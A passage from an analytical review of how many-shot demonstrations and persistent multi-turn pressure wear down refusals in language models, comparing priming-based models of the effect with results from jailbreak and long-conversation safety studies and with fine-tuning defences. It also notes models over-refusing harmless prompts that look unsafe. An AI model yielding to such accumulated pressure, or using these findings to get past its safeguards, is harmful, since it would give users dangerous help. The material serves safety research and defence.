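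Supporters of the comparison can narrow their claim to say that priming research predicts only the effect of the examples, and treat pressure and agreement as separate influences. Psycholinguists such as Mahowald and colleagues similarly leave free conversation out of their estimates. The narrower claim is reasonable for experiments with fixed demonstrations, but it predicts much less about live conversations.

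Evidence from longer conversations suggests that this loss is serious, because the number of turns alone predicts little. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn tests of eight models on harmful tasks that involve tools. Refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the multi-turn test and four refusing less, although the tests also differed in other ways. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that models refused harmless prompts that look unsafe more often as the turns accumulated. By contrast, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety declined in adversarial conversations of up to 101 turns, by more than the latest user message could explain.

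### The refusal signal as turns accumulate

Refusal rates don't show what changes inside a model during a conversation. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B as part of a safety tool, using a gate that fires when the model's internal activity, averaged over all layers, points towards refusal. The gate fired on 93.0% of 200 harmful requests from two benchmarks when they came alone, and on 89.5% when one harmless exchange on a related topic came first. The difference is seven requests, six of them from one benchmark.

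The signal was therefore fairly stable, but the researchers call this a minimal test. The gate also measures an internal tendency, and the model may comply even when the gate fires. The result doesn't count against the error-driven and evidence views, because they too predict little change after a harmless exchange.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied longer conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged gradually. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones by the models' internal activity as the turns accumulated. The refusal signal was less consistent and only weakly aligned with the harmfulness signal. A failure to detect the harm therefore does not fully explain why models complied.

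This is consistent with context weakening refusal while leaving the judgement of harm intact, but does not establish that this happens. Later messages may have been more openly harmful, which would make the harm easier to detect. The researchers also derived their refusal signal by comparing conversations in which the model complied with ones in which it did not, so the signal may reflect other differences between those conversations.

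Such measurements also assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, which may not be true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. Over conversations in which the model took on an unusual role, the direction reversed for questions about the topic under discussion, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. It stayed roughly the same for unrelated questions. A direction for ethical answers also reversed after the researchers instructed the model to answer in opposites and gave it a few examples. They did not test refusal, but a weaker refusal signal late in a conversation could partly mean that the model has begun to represent refusal differently.

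Their results also bear on whether demonstrations can stand in for live conversations. The reversals were similar whether Gemma had produced the earlier answers itself or the researchers had replayed another model's script. A science-fiction story in the context had a much weaker effect when it was clearly presented as a story. The evidence view predicts this difference, because a story is weak evidence about how the assistant behaves.

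## How the effect grows with the number of examples

The error-driven, evidence and copying views all predict that more examples have a larger effect, so growth alone doesn't distinguish them. Their predictions differ on the shape of the curve, especially whether the first example adds the most or the change starts slowly and speeds up. Experiments have shown that priming can accumulate in people, but few have measured it at enough points to draw a curve.

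### Cumulative priming in people

*Shared vs separate structural representations* describes a test of cumulative priming by the psychologist Michael Kaschak and colleagues, in which all the primes came before all the targets. English speakers first completed a block of sentence fragments that steered them towards one structure. For example, "Meghan gave the doll" leads to the prepositional form, while "Meghan gave her mother" leads to the double-object form. In the next block, fragments such as "The soldier gave" allowed either form. People were more likely to use the form they had practised, so the first block had changed their general preference and not only their next sentence.

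In two related experiments, Kaschak's group found that the strength of priming depended on how often each structure had occurred earlier in the session, but not on when. This fits a learner that counts how many times it has seen each structure. A learner that followed the toy error rule with a fixed learning rate would have been influenced most by the most recent sentences.

In Branigan and Messenger's (2016) *Consistent and cumulative effects of syntactic experience in children's sentence production*, 22 children aged three and four and 24 adults each played a picture-matching game with an experimenter in two sessions about a week apart. In each session, the experimenter described 16 pictures, half with actives ("The dog is biting the robber") and half with passives ("The robber is being bitten by the dog"). After each description, the participant described a picture of a different event.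 The table shows passives as a share of participants' active and passive descriptions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Children, after an active | 8% | 14% |
| Children, after a passive | 25% | 39% |
| Adults, after an active | 3% | 2% |
| Adults, after a passive | 12% | 10% |

Overall, the children used passives in 41 of 250 descriptions in the first session (16.4%) and in 73 of 279 in the second (26.2%), an increase of 0.59 in log-odds. The adults' share did not change significantly (7.4% to 6.1%).

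The children heard equal numbers of actives and passives from the experimenter, and they shifted towards the passive. Error-driven learning can explain the shift, because the passive was the less expected form and the children should have learned more from it. Counting explains it equally well. The experimenter used passives far more often than the children did, so a child who was only estimating how common passives are would also have raised the estimate. Adults have heard many more sentences, so eight more passives should hardly change their estimate.

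Branigan and Messenger also expected error-driven learning to make passives less surprising, and so to weaken the immediate effect of a prime in the second session. They found no weakening. For the children, the difference in log-odds between a passive and an active prime was 1.37 in the first session and 1.40 in the second. But the toy error rule on log-odds also predicts a constant difference. A passive prime adds r(1 − p) and an active one subtracts rp, so the difference is always r. Actives become more surprising as passives become less so, and the change would show only in a comparison with no prime.

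These figures show that the effects of single primes don't simply add up. If the learning rate were about 1.4 and nothing faded, eight primes of each kind would have brought the children close to using the two forms equally by the end of the first session. They were still far from that a week later, so most of the immediate effect must fade, as it does in accounts that combine slow learning with a short-lived mechanism.

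The evidence for cumulative priming in adults is mixed. Branigan and McLean, in *What children learn from adults' utterances*, found it in children but not in adults. Segaert, Wheeldon and Hagoort found that passive primes, but not active ones, affected which structure people chose, and that this effect was partly cumulative. In two experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people used the rarest structure, the s-genitive (in English, "the doctor's hat"), less and less during the session, even though they kept encountering it. They suggest that the structure was most surprising at the beginning and that people gradually returned to their usual form, but they call this explanation speculative.

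Kaschak's one-sided blocks are more relevant to a context where every demonstration shows an assistant complying. Branigan and Messenger's game, which mixed structures, is closer to a conversation that contains both answers and refusals.

### Repeated primes in an early language model

In *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues tested cumulative priming in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They put one to five primes before a target sentence that shared no nouns or verbs with them. Each additional prime made the target more probable for all four structures they tested: actives, passives and the two forms for giving ("gave her the book" and "gave the book to her").

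It is unclear how much of this growth is due to structure, because Sinclair and colleagues always compared the series of matching primes with a single prime of the opposite structure. Their sentences were short, simple and built from templates, so five in a row could make any similar sentence more probable, including one with the other structure. A comparison with five opposite primes would have removed this problem.

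Their experiment on recency is cleaner because every context had the same length. Each contained one prime and three short fillers, such as "you might come", and only the prime's position varied. The prime had a stronger effect the closer it was to the target. At the greatest distance, the effect was still fairly large for actives and passives but had dropped sharply for sentences about giving.

Recency makes any curve based on the number of examples harder to interpret. Each new prime pushes the earlier ones further from the target. The total effect could therefore level off because the older primes were losing influence, even if the model learned equally from every prime.

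### The predicted curves

The two error rules and the evidence formula each give a definite curve, and so does Reitter and colleagues' memory model. In that model, a structure's activation is the logarithm of a sum over past exposures. If all the examples are about equally recent, the sum grows in proportion to their number. Suppose that everything before the experiment counts for as much as one recent example. Then, for N examples,

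log-odds = b + c × log(1 + N)

where b is the starting point and c depends on how much random noise affects the choice.

A copying head in a transformer behaves in a similar way. Suppose N matching examples each have an attention score of s, and M other tokens each have a score of 0. The odds that attention goes to a match are then Neˢ/M, so their logarithm also grows with log N. This describes the head's attention, not the model's final output, and real demonstrations also add unrelated text, which increases M.

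In the table, the probability of the demonstrated behaviour starts at 0.7% under every rule and is close to 50% after 12 examples.

| Rule | 1 example | 4 examples | 12 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rule on probabilities (r = 0.056) | 6.2% | 21% | 50% | 94% |
| Error rule on log-odds (r = 0.5) | 1.1% | 4.6% | 52% | 95% |
| Evidence formula (g = 1.44, a = 0.5) | 2.8% | 11% | 50% | 99% |
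| Memory rule (c = 1.95) | 2.5% | 13% | 50% | 94% |

Only the error rule on probabilities rises fastest at the first example. The other three start slowly, speed up and then level off. The evidence formula and the memory rule give almost the same results up to 12 examples, and no realistic number of test requests would tell them apart in that range.

The three rules' predictions diverge once the new behaviour has become common. After 200 examples, the older behaviour would still occur about 0.5% of the time under the memory rule and about 1% of the time under the error rule on log-odds, but would have practically disappeared under the evidence formula. Distinguishing the rules therefore requires measuring very small probabilities at either end of the curve, and compliance rates from a few hundred requests are too imprecise for this.

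### The 2024 power law for refusals

The best-known curve for refusals dates from 2024. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how probable compliant answers became as demonstrations accumulated, mainly in Claude 2.0 and other models of that period. They found that a power law described the results:

average of −log p = Cn^(−α) + K

Here p is the probability the model gives to a particular compliant answer after n demonstrations, and the average is over many requests. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the demonstrations take effect, and K is a floor that remains no matter how many demonstrations there are.

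For example, let C = 5, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one demonstration, −log p is 5 and the probability is 0.7%. Every fourfold increase in the number of demonstrations halves −log p. The probability is 8% after 4 demonstrations, 29% after 16 and 54% after 64. If K were 0.5, the probability could never exceed 61%. The formula is undefined at n = 0, so it doesn't describe how the model behaves without demonstrations.

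The measure is also not the same as the compliance rate. The probability of a particular answer is the probability that the model complies at all, multiplied by the probability that it complies in just those words. In negative logarithms, the two parts add:

−log p(this answer) = −log p(complying) − log p(this answer, if complying)

Demonstrations can reduce either part. A model that picks up the length and style of the demonstrated answers will assign a higher probability to another answer in that style, even if it is no more likely to comply. The power law therefore describes a mixture of eroding refusals and ordinary imitation of style.

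Anil and colleagues found power laws in harmless tasks too, such as answering trivia questions. They took this as some evidence that refusals erode through the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. They also showed that two simplified models of induction heads produce power laws, so the result is compatible with copying.

A good fit to a power law is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because other accounts also lead to approximate power laws. Under the memory rule, once refusals have become rare, −log p(complying) is roughly e^(−b) × (1 + N)^(−c), which is close to a power law. The error rule on log-odds also approaches a power law, with an exponent of 1.

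Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same relationship in a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, although training on such contexts made the slope much flatter. Bigelow and colleagues' evidence formula also fitted the persona results well in this model, among others. Two formulas can thus describe the same model, one for the log-probability of whole answers and the other for the log-odds of "yes" or "no".

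Nothing guarantees that a newer model will have a similar curve. GPT-OSS-20B, for one, mostly kept refusing in Dai and Patel's experiment.

### Long conversations with a persistent user

GPT-OSS-20B did much worse in live conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, by Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis, tested it and two other open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, in conversations of up to 51 replies. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

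Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages, including the user's, so the sixth reply is at depth 11 and the fifty-first at depth 101. For the shorter conversations, they generated two versions of every message and followed all the branches to depth 11, which gave 2,048 paths. They did this ten times for each model and request. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labeled safe.

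| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety began to fall at about the second reply, then fell more gradually and never recovered. When GPT-OSS-20B received the medical request, the log-odds of an unsafe reply rose by 2.4 between the first reply and the sixth, and by 0.8 over the next 45 replies.

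None of the four rules predicts such an early slowdown. Each can match the first and sixth replies with suitable parameters (keeping a = 0.5 in the evidence formula), but it then predicts that at least 95% of replies will be unsafe by the fifty-first, when the actual figure was 72%.

The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the rules, because it treats every earlier reply as an example of compliance, when many of those replies were safe and also stayed in the context. A learner that adapts to its examples should settle at an intermediate rate when they are mixed. *Rapid Expectation Adaptation during Syntactic Comprehension* similarly describes adaptation in people as convergence towards the statistics of a new linguistic environment.

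But in a live conversation the model produces part of that environment itself. A Bayesian learner would not drift on average just from reading its own answers, so the early fall probably has another cause, most obviously the user's persistence.

Salmani and Lewis tried to separate the user's influence from that of the history by having the classifier label the user's messages too. As the conversation went on, the share of user messages labeled safe rose, while the share of safe replies from the assistant fell. After a depth of about 30 to 40, roughly half or more of the user's messages were labeled safe for much of the remaining conversation. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too, so this is reasonable evidence that the history has some effect. However, as the researchers point out, a message that looks harmless on its own can still pursue the original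 aim by referring back to earlier turns.

The results also depend on a single automated classifier, which might label borderline medical advice differently from a person. It might also rate a reply as less safe because the surrounding conversation is hostile. Because the classifier rated safety rather than refusal, these figures are not compliance rates.

Even if the labels are accurate, the experiment doesn't isolate what caused the decline. The number of turns, the repeated requests and the assistant's own earlier answers all increased together, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone was responsible. With only two requests, they also can't estimate how common the decline is. A more informative test would present a late request after several versions of the same history, including one with the unsafe replies replaced by refusals. If the assistant's own compliance is what wears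 down its refusals, that replacement should restore most of them.

The two experiments on GPT-OSS-20B fit the sceptic's argument about pressure. The model mostly withstood up to 128 demonstrations, but about half of its replies were unsafe by the sixth turn with a persistent user. The experiments used different requests and judges, so their results can't be compared precisely. Still, at least for this model, the number of compliant examples seems to be a poor guide to how it will behave in a conversation.

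### Average curves and single conversations

For lists of demonstrations, the S-shaped curve from the persona experiments has the best support. It is evidence against the error rule on probabilities, at least for behaviour that starts out rare, but it doesn't clearly favour any of the other three rules. The experiments on people measure too few points to distinguish between the curves, and none of the curves fits the live conversations.

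These are all averages, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. A safe-response rate of 50% could mean that every conversation has an even chance of a safe reply, or that half of the conversations have become completely unsafe and the other half haven't changed.

Suppose that a conversation stays entirely safe until it switches permanently to unsafe replies, and that each reply has a 10% chance of causing the switch. If p is the share of conversations that have already switched, the next reply changes it to

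new p = p + 0.1(1 − p)

The average curve is exactly the one that the error rule on probabilities gives with r = 0.1, although no conversation changes gradually and prediction error plays no part. The early, rapid fall in Salmani and Lewis's results could therefore come from some conversations switching quickly while others take much longer.

Averaging logarithms, as in the 2024 power law, can also mislead because a few requests that the model almost never answers can dominate the result while barely affecting the average compliance rate. If a model complies with half of the requests 90% of the time and with the other half 0.01% of the time, its average compliance rate is 45%. The average of −log p is 4.66, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.9%.

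Averages also hide differences between people. In Branigan and Messenger's study, eight of the 22 children produced no passives in the first session, but only three produced none in the second. Part of the group's increase therefore came from children who began producing passives in the second session, rather than from a small shift in every child.

Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations also report when the first unsafe reply occurs and whether the model recovers after partly complying. Researchers could then see whether conversations turn unsafe suddenly and stay that way. With fixed demonstrations, researchers can also measure a model's log-odds after each example in a single context, which would reveal a sudden jump even if the model kept refusing.

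## Whether surprising examples count for more, and what safety training changes

The error-driven, evidence and copying views make similar predictions about how the number of examples affects a model, but differ more about how their content does. A model with trained refusals already assigns a high probability to an assistant answering ordinary requests. On the error-driven view, examples of such answers should teach it almost nothing, while examples of answers to harmful requests, which it considers improbable, should teach it a great deal.

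Jumelet et al. and Zhou et al. found such an inverse frequency effect for sentence structure, and there is some evidence for it outside grammar too. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes classification experiments that added one labelled example to a fixed set and measured how far the model's overall preference between the labels moved. More surprising examples moved it further towards their own label, although the correlation was sometimes unstable.

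### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel have run the closest test of this kind on refusals. They compared three hypotheses about what the model picks up:

- Only the total number of demonstrations matters, because the model learns that this assistant answers requests.
- Only the number of harmful demonstrations matters, because the model already answers ordinary requests and learns nothing from seeing it done again.
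- Both numbers matter, and harmless demonstrations can either raise or lower compliance with harmful requests.

The error-driven view predicts the second.

The harmful demonstrations paired requests from a pool of 1,492 with answers from a modified GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses. The harmless ones came mainly from ordinary chat conversations. The researchers cut every demonstration to at most 2,000 characters so that length would vary less. In each condition, each of the 1,404 test requests appeared twice, each time after a random selection of demonstrations, which gave 2,808 results per condition.

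The first test varied the harmful share of the demonstrations from none to all in steps of a quarter, with the total fixed at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. If only the total mattered, the compliance rate would not have changed with the share. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, the rate differed significantly between shares at every total. In GPT-OSS-20B, it stayed low throughout, with small differences that were significant at four of the six totals.

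In the second test, they held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones in front of them. They then fitted a regression to the results:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B is the number of harmless ones. If harmless demonstrations have no effect, β₂ is zero. The table also gives each model's compliance rate without any demonstrations, and the change in log-odds that β₂ implies for 31 harmless demonstrations.

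| Model | Compliance without demonstrations | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +0.11 |

Only OLMo behaved as the error-driven view predicts. Thirty-one harmless demonstrations would reduce a compliance rate of 50% to 35% in Llama and 33% in Gemma. The increase in GPT-OSS-20B is tiny, and with about 42,000 results per model even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to withstand long series of harmful demonstrations but not mixtures.

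Harmful demonstrations differ from ordinary chat in topic and wording as well as in how surprising the answers are. To separate these, the researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of harmless demonstrations. One set had requests that look unsafe but are not, and the other had the harmful requests rewritten with the same sentence structure but a harmless purpose. The general trends were the same with all three sets, so similar topic or wording doesn't explain why harmful demonstrations had more effect. This favours the error-driven and evidence views over copying based on surface similarity, but attention heads that match requests by how harmful they are could still produce the result.

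Models sometimes mistakenly refuse requests that only look unsafe, so an answer to one should be a little more surprising than an answer to an ordinary question. If surprise matters, replacing these demonstrations with harmful ones should make less difference than replacing ordinary chat. Llama's results fit this prediction in contexts of 4 and 8 demonstrations, where the statistical evidence of a difference was much weaker than with ordinary chat. For Gemma, the evidence was about equally strong with both sets. These results are a hint at most, because the strength of a significance test is only a rough guide to the size of an effect.

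Comparisons between models support the error-driven view less well. GPT-OSS-20B complied least often without demonstrations, so compliant answers should have been most surprising to it and shifted it most. Under the toy rule with r = 0.5, the first harmful demonstration would add 0.45 to its log-odds of complying and 0.33 to Llama's. In fact, GPT-OSS-20B changed least. Unfamiliar writing probably doesn't explain this, because a modified version of the same model wrote the answers. Surprise can still matter within each model, but differences in surprise between models evidently don't determine which are easiest to shift.

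### How harmless examples can lower compliance

The simple error rule cannot explain the decreases in Llama and Gemma. Under that rule, a long series of expected answers would have a small positive effect, or no effect if the model treats harmless and harmful requests separately.

One of Llama's results fits this rule especially poorly. With 16 demonstrations of answered harmful requests and 48 harmless demonstrations, its compliance rate was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations. It was 7.0 points higher than with no demonstrations when the two kinds were equally common, and 17.0 points higher when harmful ones outnumbered harmless ones three to one.

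Copying can explain part of the decrease. Harmless demonstrations compete with the harmful ones for attention and so weaken their influence. But at most this should return compliance to its level without demonstrations. To lower compliance further, the attention heads would have to copy something that favours refusal, and none of the demonstrations contains a refusal.

The evidence view can explain a decrease below the starting rate, because requests, as well as answers, are evidence about the conversation. Suppose 99% of exchanges with an ordinary assistant are harmless, but only 80% of exchanges with an assistant that answers anything are. Even if both types answer every harmless request, each harmless exchange adds log(0.80/0.99), or −0.21, to the log-odds that the assistant is the second type. Dai and Patel similarly suggest that ordinary exchanges strengthen the model's inference that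 the assistant is helpful and harmless.

However, this explanation could fit the results of all four models, because the same calculation would give an increase or no change with other proportions. It would be more convincing if someone estimated the proportions independently and used them to predict which models would become more cautious after harmless demonstrations.

A longer context can also change how often a model refuses, regardless of what the context contains. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. The agents also became worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

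Context length cannot explain the result of Dai and Patel's first test, because replacing one demonstration with another leaves the length roughly unchanged. It could explain part of the decrease in the second test, where every harmless demonstration made the context longer. At 2,000 characters each, 128 demonstrations come to around 64,000 tokens, and refusal rates in the padding experiment had begun to change by that length. A control with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the decrease comes from the harmless answers themselves.

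### The effect of each training stage

Most developers release only the finished version of a model, but OLMo's developer also publishes the versions from earlier stages of training. Dai and Patel repeated their second test on these:

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) |
| After final reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) |

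After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Thirty-one demonstrations would raise a 50% compliance rate to 58%. After preference optimisation, this effect was no longer detectable. The last training stage reduced compliance overall but left the pattern unchanged.

The first row is evidence against surprise as a complete explanation, because a model at this stage already predicts answers to ordinary requests, yet those answers still affected it. They seem to have served as evidence that the assistant cooperates in general. OLMo matched the error-driven prediction only after preference optimisation, so the result of a test of surprise can depend on when in training the model is tested.

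Preference optimisation might have this effect because it can contrast refusing a harmful request with answering it, which teaches the model where to stop cooperating. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model. Dai and Patel note that the change coincided with preference optimisation, and leave open whether the model came to represent harmful requests more separately from general cooperativeness.

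*AntiPaSTO* (2026) offers a loose parallel from attempts to steer a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, by changing its internal activity. The score for successful steering fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after preference optimisation and 0.3 in the finished assistant. In a second version, which the developer trained to reason at length, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after preference optimisation, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. Steering is different from giving demonstrations, and all the scores are low, but the second version's results suggest that further training does not always make a model harder to influence.

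### Copying a format while refusing

A model that refuses may have ignored the demonstrations, or it may have picked up their pattern and refused anyway. To find out which, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either a neutral label or a phrase expressing willingness to help. They counted how often the model's replies began that way. Half of the 64 demonstrations were harmful.

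Llama used the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the willing phrase in 51.5%, so about half of these refusals began with an offer of help. It evidently copied wording from the context even when it refused. When the share of harmful demonstrations was lowest, Llama copied the neutral label in most replies but complied less often than it did without any demonstrations. A single measure of how strongly Llama follows its context could not describe both results.

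Gemma used the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model learned from the demonstrations. OLMo was in between, with the phrase in 15 to 18% of its refusals. GPT-OSS-20B generally gave a standard refusal and did not follow the format.

The conclusion about Gemma goes somewhat beyond the evidence. An offer of help is a strange way to begin a refusal, so a model that readily copied formats might still leave it out. The neutral label would be a fairer test, but Gemma rarely copied the label even when it complied.

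The sentence forms studied in priming research are more like an opening phrase than like a decision to comply. Llama's results therefore support the sceptic's suggestion that priming might predict the form of a refusal better than whether the model refuses. But the models differ so much that even this narrower prediction would need testing separately in each.

### Starting level and responsiveness

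Safety training could protect a model by lowering its starting level, which is the probability of compliance without demonstrations, or by reducing its responsiveness, which is how far each demonstration shifts the log-odds of compliance. The table compares the two in a simplified case where every demonstration shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

| | No demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
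|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (start −4.6, step 0.5) | 1% | 60% | 99.5% |
| Lower starting level (start −9.2, step 0.5) | 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| Lower responsiveness (start −4.6, step 0.25) | 1% | 11% | 60% |

The two kinds of training give similar results at 20 demonstrations but very different ones at zero. Beyond that, lower responsiveness protects more.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure the two separately. Their formula treats the context as evidence for or against a behaviour. In log-odds, its central part is

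log-odds of the behaviour = log [ρ / (1 − ρ)] + Kn × log (P⁺ / P⁻)

Here ρ is the prior, n is the number of examples and K is how much each example counts. P⁺ is the probability of an example if the behaviour is present, and P⁻ its probability otherwise. Training that only changed ρ would move the line up or down without changing its slope.

Arora and colleagues fitted this formula to the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and to the base model it was trained from. The tests included harmful requests and yes-or-no questions about three undesirable personality traits. The assistant version had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but given enough examples, both models assigned those behaviours a probability close to 1. They concluded that training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the start without making it harder to learn from context.

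Two of their own results weaken this conclusion. First, three formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the assistant-trained models about as well as the Bayesian one. All four had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, so the data give little reason to prefer the Bayesian formula, whose parameters they interpret. Second, the Bayesian formula was better at predicting long contexts from the first 5% of the examples, but only in small networks with an artificial language.

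The second comes from training those small networks to favour one of five patterns. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. Preference optimisation also changed the probabilities of examples under each pattern, and all the formulas fitted less well as it continued. This agrees with the OLMo result, in which preference optimisation changed how the model responded to demonstrations.

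Anil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary safety training when they tracked models of the Claude 2.0 period through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both stages made harmful answers less likely at the start, but neither changed the exponent in their power law, which measures how quickly demonstrations take effect.

They also trained the model more specifically, on contexts with up to ten harmful demonstrations paired with harmless final answers, and then tested it on contexts with up to 30. Again, the starting level improved but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning gave the same result as supervised training.

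They also found that after the supervised version of this training, the model already gave the desired harmless answers, and adding examples of such answers to the context no longer made them more probable. The error-driven view predicts this because a fully expected answer produces no error. The evidence view also predicts it, because the examples would give the model no new information about the assistant.

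### Why stronger refusals barely enlarge each step

Under the error rule on log-odds, the inverse frequency effect is compatible with an unchanged response to demonstrations. Safety training makes compliance more surprising, so each compliant example has more influence, which cancels part of the training's benefit. But this extra influence is negligible, because no example can add more than r to the log-odds of compliance.

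The table shows what happens with r = 0.5 as the starting probability falls.

| Starting probability of compliance | Added by the first example | Example at which compliance passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 6th |
| 1% | 0.495 | 11th |
| 0.01% | 0.49995 | 21st |
| 0.0001% | 0.4999995 | 30th |

When training reduces the starting probability from 1% to 0.01%, the first example's effect grows by about 1%, but the log-odds start 4.6 lower, and it takes about nine more examples to make up that difference.

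The effect of surprise depends on how it is measured. Psycholinguists often use surprisal, −log p, which has no upper limit and doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 as probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. If learning were proportional to surprisal, stronger refusals would make the steps considerably larger. At a rate of 0.1, each example would remove about a tenth of the remaining distance to even odds while compliance was very unlikely. Moving the starting log-odds from −10 to −20 would then require about 7 more examples, compared with 20 under the error rule. The error rule is the more natural assumption for a process like neural network training, where the change in log-odds depends on 1 − p.

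The ceiling also limits what an experiment on surprise can find. Two harmful requests that a model would answer 1% and 0.01% of the time should have practically the same effect as demonstrations, so comparing them would not show whether surprise matters. A request that the model answers half the time should have about half their effect. Dai and Patel divided demonstrations into harmless and harmful, which captures the largest contrast in surprise but also changes the meaning of the requests. A better experiment would measure each model's probability of answering every demonstrated request, and include enough borderline requests to see whether the effect changes gradually.

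On the evidence view, an example's contribution in Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the prior, so a lower prior leaves every step unchanged. If safety training changed only the starting level, we would therefore expect the results of Arora et al. and Anil et al. on either view.

### Training against demonstrations

Training can change how strongly a model responds to harmful demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Many contained a long series of bad answers followed by an appropriate final one. In half of these, the series appeared as real earlier turns, and in the other half as an imitation conversation inside the user's message. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

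They measured the slope of the model's resistance as demonstrations accumulated, where a negative slope means that bad answers become more probable. For demonstrations of insulting the user, the slope went from −0.013 before training to 0.001 after, which is practically flat. On three sets of harmful requests, the slopes after training were −0.011, 0.002 and 0.010, so the demonstrations kept some of their effect on only one set.

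Fine-tuning also improved the replies. After 48 demonstrations of insults, two automatic judges rated only 3 to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97 to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On the set of harmful requests where a negative slope remained, the share rose from about 55% to 98%. The fine-tuned model could still learn from context, because it performed as well as before on a task that it could learn only from examples. It also refused no more harmless requests than before. However, the judges preferred the original model's style in ordinary conversations.

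This contradicts the earlier finding that such training leaves the exponent unchanged, although Nina Panickssery worked on both papers. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the imitation conversations. They report that without these conversations, the training did not generalise beyond its own examples.

Another likely reason is the length of the training contexts. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so many of their tests were longer than anything in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 65 demonstrations for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful requests, and tested on no more than 48. Their model may have learned to resist series of the lengths it saw in training while still responding to much longer ones. They estimate from the slope that remained on one set that failures would begin at around 256 demonstrations, which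 would need a context four times as long as the model can read.

Even with this uncertainty, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ordinary safety training seems mainly to lower the starting level, at least in the older models that researchers have measured, while training that includes harmful demonstrations can also reduce responsiveness. For example, the standard version of Llama-3.1-8B eventually adopted harmful behaviour in Arora and colleagues' experiments, but the fine-tuned version mostly did not in the later experiments.

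### More training of the same kind

Responsiveness might also fall simply with more training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of various cultural disagreements, such as individual freedom against group loyalty. After varying amounts of training, they tested which side each model chose by default and whether it could follow an explicit instruction to choose the other.

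Supervised training shifted the model's default behaviour almost completely within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, while the model's ability to follow the opposite instruction declined more gradually. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning also had both effects, and weaker limits on how far the model could move from its original behaviour made it harder to steer. The model also became harder to steer on topics that the training had not covered.

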